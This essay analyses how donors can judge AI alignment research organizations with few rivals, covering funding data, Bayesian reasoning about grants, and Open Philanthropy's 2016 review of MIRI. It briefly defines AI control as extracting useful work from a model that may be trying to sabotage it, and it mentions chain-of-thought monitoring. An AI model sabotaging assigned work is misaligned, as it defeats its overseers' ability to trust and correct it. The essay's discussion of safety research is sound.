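# Judging alignment research organizations when there are few others to compare them with

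## Alignment research organizations, their funders and the problem of comparison

AI alignment research is technical work that aims to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than any that exist now. It is part of the wider field of AI safety. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* defines technical AI safety as work "intended to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects". Some researchers work on interpretability, examining the computations inside a trained model to learn how it reaches its answers. Others work on AI control, designing ways to get useful work out of a model that may be trying to sabotage that work. A smaller number prove theorems about idealized agents.

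A group usually organizes its work around a research agenda, a set of linked questions and methods for making AI systems do what people intend. Some agendas are much more closely tied to present systems than others. Researchers in sparse coding take an existing language model and try to break its internal activity into components that a person can name. Vanessa Kosoy and a few colleagues pursue the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and machines and specifies what it would mean for the two to be aligned.

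### Where the work happens

An independent research organization employs full-time researchers to work on an agenda it chooses. Most are nonprofits with little to sell, so they depend on grants. Redwood Research, which pioneered AI control, and the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group, are two examples. A few, such as the interpretability company Goodfire, are businesses.

A university group is a professor working with doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The university typically pays the professor, outside grants pay for much of the rest, and conference reviewers decide which papers to accept. The group has to produce theses as well as results, but if a research agenda fails, the professor keeps their job and can try something else.

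Safety teams inside AI companies are funded by their employer's revenue and investment. They can work on models that outsiders have not seen, but the company decides what they study and how much they publish. Arb Research estimated that safety staff made up less than 5% of the workforce at each of the five large companies it profiled. These teams can also drop a line of work fairly easily. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, after they did badly on practical tasks. An independent organization that has hired its whole staff around one agenda would find such a change much harder.

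Philanthropic money reaches independent organizations through grantmakers, who investigate and recommend grants on behalf of a funder. A grantmaker may recommend general support, which the organization can spend as it chooses. In 2025, for instance, the funder Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact, a training organization, $25.6 million of general support over three years. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes alternatives that include paying for only part of the work, promising more money if the grantee reaches certain milestones, or backing the same team for a different project. In each case the grantmaker needs another organization, project or use of the money to compare with the one being considered.

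### A small field, finely divided

The most detailed headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in September 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, and that another 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese based the technical figure on a list of 67 active organizations, looking at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published output before making what McAleese called an intuitive guess.

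The true number is probably higher. One commenter said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the list had 30. Another noticed that McAleese kept revising the figures for past years upward, and inferred that the current count might be too low by 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that the revisions were partly due to a change in the model. In May 2026 the grantmaker Marcus Abramovitch extended the same growth curve and got about 1,400 people, technical and non-technical combined. His estimate was in a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a post by Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving. One of Muehlhauser's colleagues thought that was also too low, because McAleese had missed company staff and academics.

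Much of the disagreement is over whom to count. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment" alone, a category made up mostly of company teams that adjust a model's behavior after initial training. That is close to McAleese's total for the whole technical field. Publication counts also suggest a broader field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 1,282 AI safety papers in 2025 at the conferences it covers, 6.4% of all accepted papers, up from 34 in 2020.

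For someone judging a single organization, the total matters less than how it is divided. The organizations on McAleese's list average nine people, and more than half have five or fewer. McAleese sorts them into 17 categories, seven of which contain only one organization. This makes organizations look somewhat more isolated than they are, because each is assigned to only one category. Geodesic, a group of four people, is the only organization listed under monitoring of chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), but OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published on that subject in 2025.

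Arb Research cut the field more finely, by agenda, and also listed funders. A selection:

| Agenda | Aim | Estimated full-time staff | Funders listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents covering people and AI | 3 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA (a British research agency), UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Understand how the brain produces social instincts, and adapt some of them for artificial general intelligence | 1–5 | Astera Institute |
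| Heuristic explanations | Formal explanations of a neural network that predict when it will behave in extreme ways | 1–10 | None |
| Developmental interpretability | Trace how structure forms inside a model during training | 10–50 | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds |
| Sparse coding | Break a model's activity into nameable components | 50–100 | AI companies, Coefficient Giving, Long-Term Future Fund and others |
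| Iterative alignment | Adjust a model by optimizing its outputs | Over 500 | Most of the industry |

These figures are rough. Arb's staff spent about two hours on each entry, and some of the ranges span a factor of ten. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too wide for this imprecision to explain. A donor to sparse coding can compare different groups' results. Arb listed 44 outputs in that field from 2025, including a finding that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes the features are real parts of the model. The learning-theoretic agenda has only three people, and a donor has nobody to compare them with, although four funders have taken an interest.

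### Who pays

There are also few funders. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, 2026, gives the following amounts for AI safety. Manifund, itself a funding platform, describes many of these figures as best guesses. A dash means the bulletin gives no figure.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
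| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B | Post by a managing director |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | – | $200M | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | – | $100M | Upper limit of a plan for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | $100M | Job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $64M | Main round of 2026 |
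| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | – | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | 0 | $11M | Extrapolated from giving so far |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | – | about $10M | Share of a €50M pledge over several years |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $8M | Extrapolated from giving so far |
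| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | Money left by its predecessor |

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, accounts for about 72% of the 2025 amounts and 54% of those expected for 2026. Both shares are approximate because Manifund counts some money in two rows, has no 2025 figure for Astralis, and notes that Coefficient's public database omits some large grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organization. Coefficient's own figures cover a narrower category of technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that commitments in this category were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026.

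The funding is growing very quickly and its sources are becoming more varied, though they are less varied than the thirteen rows suggest. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna supplies most of Coefficient's money, also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, that fund's founding donor, provided the rest. Both men are also backers of Lightcone Commons. Manifund's founder, Austin Chen (2026), suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that both fortunes depend heavily on AI, in which case one bad year for the industry could shrink them together.

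An organization that wants a second funder's opinion of its work has few places to ask. According to Manifund, six of the thirteen funders take general applications, and those six expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Several of them make only small grants. The Transformative AI Fund typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000, which might pay one researcher for a year but could not fund a laboratory. When asked why some well-regarded organizations still had funding gaps, Muehlhauser said that some were trying to diversify their funders and that money from elsewhere was scarcer than Coefficient's. If Coefficient withdrew its funding, few organizations could replace it.

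### What a donor to malaria nets can see

Donors have far more evidence for judging charities that hand out bed nets or cash than for judging alignment research organizations. Several charities, including the Against Malaria Foundation, distribute nearly the same insecticide-treated nets. Surveyors can visit households months later and count the nets still hanging over beds, and researchers have measured the effect of nets on child deaths in randomized trials. An evaluator can therefore estimate how much each charity spends to prevent a death, and notice when one spends twice as much as another working in similar conditions. Researchers can evaluate cash programs in much the same way, by comparing the earnings and food consumption of families who received money with those of similar families who didn't. The estimates still involve judgment, particularly in weighing a life saved against a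 higher income, but an evaluator can apply the same measures to each charity and rank them on the results.

In principle, Coefficient can compare grants in a common unit. According to an 80,000 Hours article, it wants each dollar it spends to do at least 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In AI safety, however, grantmakers seldom calculate whether a grant meets that standard. They mostly rely on personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants, and use calculations for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference. 80,000 Hours is well placed to know this because Coefficient is its main funder and the article's author used to work at Coefficient. The results of similar grants are the closest to what an evaluator of bed-net charities uses, but they are also the most likely to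 be missing when only one organization works on a research agenda.

### Why research is harder to judge

Even if every agenda had more rival organizations, research would be hard to assess this way, in part because its results come late. Alignment researchers work largely on problems that they expect from future systems, so the decisive test of a method may come years after the grant that paid for it. Until then, a donor sees papers, theorems and software, and has to judge how much each one advances the final aim. The philanthropic successes that 80,000 Hours cites were also slow to produce results. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick funded the research that led to the contraceptive pill. A reviewer a few years into either project would have found few outcomes to measure.

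Most research attempts also fail, and funders expect them to. Grantmakers in this field reason somewhat like venture capitalists, counting on one large success to make up for many failures. If a charity that distributes bed nets fails to deliver them, something has gone wrong, but a research group with no major result after three years may have made a good bet and lost, or its idea may have been poor. Its record will look much the same either way. When many groups work on the same agenda, a donor can at least check whether others got further with the same tools.

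Alignment research is also hard to understand well enough to judge. Arb Research processed a year's output of alignment papers and forum posts for its review, but its staff described themselves as non-specialists in almost all of it. They also conceded that they mostly captured work on problems clear enough to write a paper about. David Matolcsi was the only critic they listed for the learning-theoretic agenda, and also the only one for heuristic explanations. Grantmakers try to make up for the limits of their own knowledge, and for applicants who may present their results in a flattering light, by consulting neutral experts and the applicants' former colleagues. But when only three people work on an agenda, most of those who understand it in detail are the applicants themselves.

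A donor looking at such an organization will often find a large grant from Coefficient Giving, perhaps a smaller one from another funder, a few technical papers, and no other group attempting the same thing. The grantmaker may have found the work excellent, or may have found it middling and funded it anyway because the problem seemed important and nobody else was working on it. The donor therefore can't judge the quality of the work from the grant alone.

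## What a grant shows about the funder's confidence

How much a grant shows about a group depends on the alternatives the funder turned down, so a donor first has to work out what those were.

### What else the money could have bought

The funder could have paid for the same agenda elsewhere, such as in a university, or left it to a company with its own safety team. It could also have backed another agenda aimed at the same problem, helped start a new team, or kept the money and waited for something better.

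A donor can estimate how many groups were doing the same work from the papers and posts that Arb Research listed for each agenda in 2025. In machine learning, the last-named author is usually the head of the group. The review's page on *Sparse Coding* lists 43 outputs with their authors, and 22 different people are named last. Two of them, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, were at Google DeepMind, and a few probably don't lead a group, so the number of groups may be between 15 and 20. Nanda is an author of 12 of the 43 outputs, so the work is less evenly spread than the number of groups suggests. Still, a funder who disliked one group's proposal had plenty of others to approach.

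Far fewer groups work on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behavior. The research organization Timaeus applies it to developmental interpretability, an agenda under which Arb names no other organization. The review's page on *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* lists 12 outputs. Five have Jesse Hoogland or Daniel Murfet, both connected with Timaeus, as an author. The other seven each come from a different set of people, which suggests that a funder interested in how models change during training had eight groups to choose from. But judging by the titles, only one of those seven is about singular learning theory, and it has two authors, so a funder who wanted work on that theory had only Timaeus and perhaps that pair.

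There is even less work on heuristic explanations, the Alignment Research Center's agenda. Arb found five outputs, one of which is a critique.

These counts have several weaknesses. According to the review's *Methodology*, an agenda may be a set of shared methods, a set of shared aims, or just people who follow the same leader, and the same work can appear under several agendas. Hoogland and Murfet also appear under data attribution, which traces a model's behavior back to its training data. Arb used only public information and warned that leaving someone out was not strong evidence about their relevance. It also missed at least one large funder of Timaeus. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records $1,557,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the organization in January 2025. The counts also don't show which groups wanted money, and a professor with a full laboratory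 may have no use for another grant.

A funder can have many agendas to choose from for a given problem but few substitutes for a particular approach. Arb tagged each agenda with the problems it might help to solve. One of developmental interpretability's tags is for goals that fit a model's training but go wrong in new situations. More than 20 other agendas have the same tag, including reverse engineering, with an estimated 100 to 200 full-time staff. A funder who cared only about that problem had many options, but one who thought singular learning theory might explain something the other agendas couldn't had almost none. In its first progress report, Timaeus (2024) listed as a main uncertainty whether the theory was useful in deep learning, since nobody knew if its central quantities could be estimated for realistic models. A funder who wanted to find out had few other groups to fund.

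Starting a new team has become more realistic. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) is an open call for people who want to found AI safety initiatives. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute, 12 days after first talking with him. In 2026, a grantmaker unhappy with the only group on an agenda could look for someone to start a second. The search might still fail if only a handful of people understand the theory, and Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

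Keeping the money has become less attractive. Coefficient now believes that money an organization receives today is worth more than the same money in two years, because organizations need time to hire and expand. The money may also not be there later. When Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years, one person reported an AI estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. A funder whose wealth depends on AI has good reason to spend while it can, including on groups it would have passed over when waiting looked better.

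### Where the funder sets its bar

A funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving halved its published bar for global health and wellbeing to about 1,000x. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that, at this bar, each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a health program, that works out to $100 for each year of healthy life it saves.

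| Date | Approximate bar for global health and wellbeing | Reasons Coefficient gave for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 1,000x | – |
| October 2023 | 2,100x | Smaller assets, changes in how it divided its money, better opportunities |
| December 2025 | 2,000x | Larger assets and more spending, partly offset by better opportunities |
| July 2026 | 1,000x | More money expected in future from Good Ventures and other funders |

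The change doesn't apply to AI safety. 80,000 Hours gave a multiple of 2,000 for Coefficient's grants in general. That figure matches the old bar for global health, and Coefficient has published no equivalent for AI.

The best public account of how Open Philanthropy sets a bar for AI safety is from January 2023. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with its own large philanthropic funds, had just collapsed, and shares in Meta, the source of Moskovitz's fortune, had fallen. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI safety, biosecurity and related areas while it decided how much pickier to be. Its staff ranked nearly every grant from the previous 18 months, along with some from the FTX funders. Of any two grants, they ranked higher the one they would keep if they could make only one. Sometimes they ranked parts of a grant separately, because the first million dollars could be worth much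 more to a project than the second. They then divided the list into tiers, calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier, and compared that with a budget that would make their capital last for decades.

They decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 only under certain conditions, such as when the grant took little time to investigate. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own grants over the period, by dollars, would have passed with the bar at tier 4, and about 70% with it at tier 5. The author's best estimate was 55%, so close to half of the money had gone to grants that might not have passed a few months later. The author stressed that this didn't make them bad grants.

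A donor looking at an older grant should therefore check when the funder made it. A grant from early 2022 had to clear a lower bar than one from early 2023. The current bar for AI safety is harder to pin down. Coefficient's spending in the area has grown about sixfold since 2024, which would lower the bar, but the number of good proposals has also grown. Coefficient also says that its main constraint is staff time, so a small organization that would be good value for money may not get a grant if a grantmaker would need weeks to understand it.

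Commenters on the 2023 post asked Open Philanthropy to publish its tiers, and several people offered to let it publish the results for their own organizations, which included Rethink Priorities and Lightcone. A donor can ask a grantee whether its funder has ever said how close the grantee came to the funding bar.

### Reading the grant itself

Public grant pages often give little detail. The page for Good Ventures' grant to Timaeus gives the amount, the date, the purpose (operating expenses) and a sentence about the research. A donor who wants to know more will usually have to ask the grantee.

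The size of a grant is most informative when compared with what the organization asked for. A funder who gives half may have doubts about the group, or may think the second half would achieve less. Even full funding of a large request is ambiguous now, because Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to return with bigger plans. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research on that basis. In such cases, the funder shows its confidence by asking for a bigger plan.

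A funder who provides a tenth of an organization's income may only be taking a small gamble on it, but a funder who provides most of the income knows that stopping could close the organization, and may therefore keep funding it through a bad period.

A grant's length can suggest how close it was to the funding bar. In 2023 Open Philanthropy was wary of implying long commitments to its tier 5 grantees, because it thought it might raise the bar again. A one-year grant to a well-known group may therefore mean that the funder came close to declining, but it may also mean only that the group asked for one year.

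Conditions and written reservations are the most direct evidence of doubt, when the funder discloses them. Open Philanthropy, for example, stated strong reservations about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research when it supported the institute in 2016. General support suggests that the funder trusts the leaders' judgment, while funding tied to milestones suggests less trust, or at least that the funder wanted to check progress along the way.

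A renewal is better evidence than a first grant because the funder has seen some of the work. Coefficient recently renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, with $68 million over three years. It describes this as more than double its support over the previous four years, so the average rose from less than $8.5 million a year to nearly $23 million. Few funders would increase their support so much if the earlier work had disappointed them. The $160 million for Resolution went to a new organization, so it reflects confidence in its leader, Geoffrey Irving, and in his plan.

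A grant from Coefficient, the largest funder in the field, may reflect the opinion of only two people. A typical grant now needs active approval from just one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient has cut the most steps for grants it considers clearly above its bar for funding, so a quick decision may be a sign of enthusiasm.

### How far a grant should change an estimate

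Some illustrative numbers can show a donor how much the lack of rivals weakens the evidence from a grant. Suppose that before hearing about any grant, the donor thinks an organization has a 30% chance of being strong and a 70% chance of being mediocre. Suppose also that when an agenda has many rival organizations, funders support 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the mediocre ones.

Out of 100 such organizations, 30 are strong and 24 of those get a grant. Of the 70 mediocre ones, 14 get a grant. That makes 38 grants, 24 of them to strong groups:

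(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

On an agenda with few rivals, suppose that funders support 95% of strong groups and 70% of mediocre ones, because otherwise nobody would do the work. Now the grant raises the estimate only from 30% to 37%:

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.775 ≈ 37%

| Illustrative figures | Many rivals | Few rivals |
|---|---|---|
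| Strong groups that get a grant | 80% | 95% |
| Mediocre groups that get a grant | 20% | 70% |
| Likelihood ratio of a grant | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Chance the group is strong, given a grant | 63% | 37% |
| Chance the group is strong, given a refusal | 10% | 7% |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a grant is if the group is strong than if it is mediocre. It falls from 4 to about 1.4, mostly because mediocre groups now get funded so often.

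Unlike a grant, a refusal is stronger evidence when a group has few rivals. With many rivals, a strong group has a 20% chance of missing out, so a refusal is fairly weak evidence against a group and leaves a 10% chance that it is strong. With few rivals, a strong group would miss out only 5% of the time, and a refusal leaves a 7% chance. If a funder who badly wants work on an agenda turns down the only group doing it, something is probably wrong. But funders publish their grants and rarely their refusals, so a donor who sees no grant usually can't tell whether the organization was refused or never applied.

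The same calculation can include details of the grant. Suppose that among funded groups working on an agenda that few others pursue, strong groups are twice as likely as mediocre ones to get a much larger renewal. Learning of such a renewal would raise the estimated chance that a group is strong from 37% to 54%. With these numbers, the renewal is more informative than the original grant.

A grant is better evidence of a group's quality when the funder's reviewers can recognize strong work, and a low acceptance rate is not enough to show that they can. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received over 800 applications from 466 institutions for the first round of its Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101, sent full proposals to expert reviewers, and funded 60, or about 7% of the applicants. If 30% of the applicants were strong, UK AISI could have reached that rate by funding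 20% of the strong ones and 2% of the others. A grant would then raise the probability that a group is strong from 30% to 81%. If it instead funded 10% of the strong applicants and 6% of the others, the acceptance rate would be about the same, but a grant would raise the probability only to 42%.

### If the bar is fixed

Some grantmakers would object that they make any grant they estimate will do enough good per dollar, rather than choosing between the groups on an agenda. A group without rivals would then have to meet the same standard as everyone else. Coefficient's behavior gives this some support, since it expects to keep turning down many AI safety proposals, even good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. If the objection holds, 70% is probably too high a funding rate for mediocre groups on an empty agenda. At 40%, a grant would raise the estimate to 50%.

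A funder's bar depends on the opportunities and money available. In 2023 Open Philanthropy set its bar for AI safety by ranking grants against each other, and it described the result to its grantmakers by pointing to particular grants near the cutoff. The global health bar works similarly. According to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), new and better opportunities partly explain why the bar barely fell while spending rose. GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, sets its threshold so that it expects to fund everything above it. As its expected income grew in 2026, it lowered the threshold from 8 to 6 times its benchmark, and estimated that this might lead to about $90 million of grants that it wouldn't otherwise have made that year.

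The objection also has a problem even if the bar never moves. An estimate of value per dollar depends on how important the problem is and how little other work there is on it, as well as on the quality of the group. Suppose a grantmaker thinks that progress on a neglected agenda is worth three times as much as the same progress on a crowded one. A group working on the neglected agenda can then meet the bar with a third as much progress per dollar, and the grantmaker may be right to fund it. The grant is therefore good evidence that the grantmaker thought the money well spent, but much weaker evidence that they thought the research was excellent.

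### When several funders agree

Grants from several funders are stronger evidence than a grant from one if the funders judged the work independently. The learning-theoretic agenda has four funders and three researchers. At the illustrative rates for an agenda with few rivals, four independent judgments would raise the estimate from 30% to 59%. If one funder judged the work and the other three followed, the estimate would rise only to 37%, the same as with a single grant.

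Funders can follow each other without being lazy. Suppose each one starts with no opinion, studies an organization, and reaches the right verdict two times in three. The first funder likes the organization and makes a grant, and so does the second. The third is unimpressed, but sees that two others approved and reasonably concludes that two favorable verdicts outweigh one unfavorable one, so it makes a grant too. The fourth can't learn anything from the third grant, because the third funder would have made it whatever its own verdict, so the fourth is in the same position and also follows. Economists call this an information cascade. However many funders join, their grants reflect only the first two verdicts. If the organization is mediocre, the first two will both misjudge it one time in nine, and all the others will follow them. The same process can work against a good organization if the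 first two funders turn it down.

Some AI safety funders also look independent of each other but aren't. The Timaeus grant appears on Good Ventures' website, but Open Philanthropy recommended it, so the two funders' support reflects one judgment. Before counting a second funder as a second opinion, a donor should find out whether its staff read the research themselves and whether they already knew about the first grant.

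Global health has an unusually good example of a real second opinion. In 2025 Coefficient Giving and GiveWell each estimated the value of a sample of the other's grants. On GiveWell's grants, which mostly pay for well-tested health programs, Coefficient's estimates were only 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's. On Coefficient's own grants, many of them for research and policy work, its estimates were about three times as high. A similar exercise in 2022, with different grants and researchers, found a gap of only 1.27 times. The two organizations have worked together for years and use similar methods, and they still disagreed most where the evidence was weakest. Independent reviewers of an obscure alignment agenda would probably disagree at least as much. If all of the agenda's funders seem to agree, some of them most likely relied on the others.

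## Judging research that few people are qualified to review

A grant to the only group working on an agenda is weak evidence of the quality of its research, so a donor who wants to judge the research needs somebody to read it. Open Philanthropy tried this in 2016 with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and published its reasoning at length because it and others had found MIRI so hard to assess.

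### The 2016 review of MIRI

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it mostly wrote and organized events about the dangers of advanced AI, and it moved to technical research in 2013. Under its Agent Foundations agenda, it tried to describe mathematically how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. MIRI's leaders thought that engineers without such a description would probably make disastrous mistakes when building a very capable system. Few people elsewhere worked on these problems, and MIRI was not part of academia.

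Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy wanted to see work by newer staff, as a guide to what another new hire might contribute, and to avoid older papers that its advisor Paul Christiano might have worked on. Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

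Four technical advisors (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read the four results that MIRI had written up, with two advisors reading each result. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews, usually two per paper. One paper got only one because Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone with the right background. MIRI presented the remaining result, "logical induction", in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy's staff. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisors then met for a day to discuss what they had read.

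The advisors considered relevance and progress separately. They mostly doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from advanced AI, though some thought it would help. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems use deep learning, which makes the scenario they thought worst for the agenda more likely.

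The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. A draft by Vanessa Kosoy, who now leads the learning-theoretic agenda, got very mixed reviews. The advisors thought the five results together were about what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. They expected a supervised student to do substantially more.

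MIRI had predicted this reaction. Before the review, it said that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, good and bad work were about equally likely to get a poor review, so Open Philanthropy could learn little from one. Open Philanthropy reported the prediction but saw no better way to evaluate the work, apart from the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

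Dewey later gave a reason to take the reviews more seriously. The reviewers had generally described the papers' aims and conclusions accurately, and in several cases some of them had thought the work novel and impressive. People who hadn't understood the work would probably have been vaguer and more dismissive. Dewey thought there was about a 10% chance that the agenda, if it matured, would significantly help researchers build aligned AI.

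### Why MIRI still got a grant

A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and let it hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy decided against this, mainly because of the review, and recommended $500,000. It gave these reasons for recommending anything at all:

| Reason | Stronger because there were few alternatives? |
|---|---|
| The verdict might be wrong, since few people had worked on the subject or could judge it | Yes |
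| Traditional funders were unlikely to support the research, even if it was valuable | Yes |
| The grant would add people and unusual ideas to a very small field | Yes |
| MIRI worked only on AI risk and could use more money immediately | Partly |
| The research might improve, especially under a new machine learning agenda | No |
| MIRI had described the alignment problem early and in detail | No |
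| It had inspired or helped other useful people and projects, and might do so again | No |
| It shared Open Philanthropy's values | No |
| Its senior staff had given the review a lot of time, and would probably have to give more | No |

These reasons for the grant include the possibilities that MIRI's research was better than it looked and that it would improve, but not a judgment that it was good. A donor who took the grant as approval of the research would have been badly mistaken.

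Open Philanthropy thought it could defend giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, so it chose the amount partly to signal its attitude. It expected to give similar amounts to its stronger academic grantees, but explained that MIRI's research alone didn't merit the comparison. It planned to reassess MIRI more deeply after two years. To renew the grant, it would probably need a stronger case for the research, impressive results from the new agenda, or some other new benefit.

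### Was the verdict fair?

All four advisors had a background in machine learning or favored approaches based on it, and critics thought this might have given them a shared blind spot. Christiano was a partial exception. He had started with MIRI's approach before moving toward machine learning, and he was the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that his optimism might come from a deeper understanding of the problem. One critic named eight other people who knew MIRI's research and could have reviewed it, but three of them had joined MIRI by then. An organization with a small research agenda often wants to hire the people who know it well enough to review it.

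Others objected to the comparison with a graduate student. One donor who knew the mathematics doctoral students at Oxford thought MIRI's output might match that of some of the most talented among them. The donor also argued that much of MIRI's achievement lay in stating problems precisely, and that the solutions were sometimes easy after that. Steinhardt answered that the reviewers had considered this too. One of them, for example, asked why the main properties in a paper were the right ones to study, and complained that the paper left out how much computation was needed.

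The donor largely accepted the point, so the remaining disagreement was about what to conclude when researchers can't explain clearly why their work matters. The donor gave MIRI some benefit of the doubt after repeatedly seeing its researchers fail to get an idea across and then succeed more than a year later. The donor thought Open Philanthropy was more inclined to suspect that there wasn't much to explain.

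Dewey thought outsiders' lack of interest was probably misleading in the case of MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Dewey was fairly sure that the work was a significant advance in philosophy, mostly because a few philosophers who had studied it seriously thought so. It had won few advocates in the profession, which Dewey blamed on poor communication and social distance. The same problems might have explained the lack of interest in MIRI's Agent Foundations research, but Dewey knew of no comparable group of well-informed outsiders who admired that research.

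### The later grants

| Year | Open Philanthropy's general support for MIRI | How it explained the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Value in MIRI, with strong reservations about its research |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | One very positive review, and less worry about appearing to endorse MIRI |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Combined judgments of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Combined judgments of a committee |

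The 2017 review was about logical induction. A logical inductor is an algorithm that keeps revising its probabilities for mathematical statements. It treats the probabilities like prices in a betting market and sets them so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Open Philanthropy said that the reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and that it had previously found nobody comparable who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. On balance, its advisors' opinions still left Open Philanthropy skeptical, but it was now more confident that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

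The weight of one enthusiastic review depends on how many people the funder asked. Suppose a qualified reader has a 30% chance of being enthusiastic about strong work and a 10% chance of being enthusiastic about mediocre work. If the funder asks one reader, who is enthusiastic, the likelihood ratio is 3. If it asks ten and exactly one is enthusiastic, the ratio for all ten reviews is about 0.3, so together they count against the work. Open Philanthropy had already heard from twelve reviewers, though most of them had not assessed logical induction, and Open Philanthropy rated the new reviewer unusually highly. When a critic later asked about its criteria for the grant, Open Philanthropy said it had relied largely on this reviewer's reasoning and didn't have permission to share the reasoning or the reviewer's name.

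After that, the published explanations became very short. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) attributes the amount to its committee for effective altruism support and describes the pros and cons as similar to before. Open Philanthropy repeated this almost word for word in 2020. Neither announcement mentions a new technical review. A donor could not safely infer from the large increase that Open Philanthropy liked the earlier work, although a large increase usually suggests that.

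In December 2020 MIRI wrote that the research it had launched in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In 2024 it gave priority to policy and public communication because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Neither event proves the 2016 reviewers right, because the research that failed was mostly unpublished and different from what they had read, and the 2024 decision was largely about how fast AI was advancing.

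Agent Foundations still has admirers. Kosoy's agenda has four funders. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on the related problem of estimating mathematical quantities without proving them. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $103,000 for Sam Eisenstat's research; he had joined MIRI after the review. But these efforts are small and have had little influence on the methods AI companies use to align their models.

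### What studies of peer review have found

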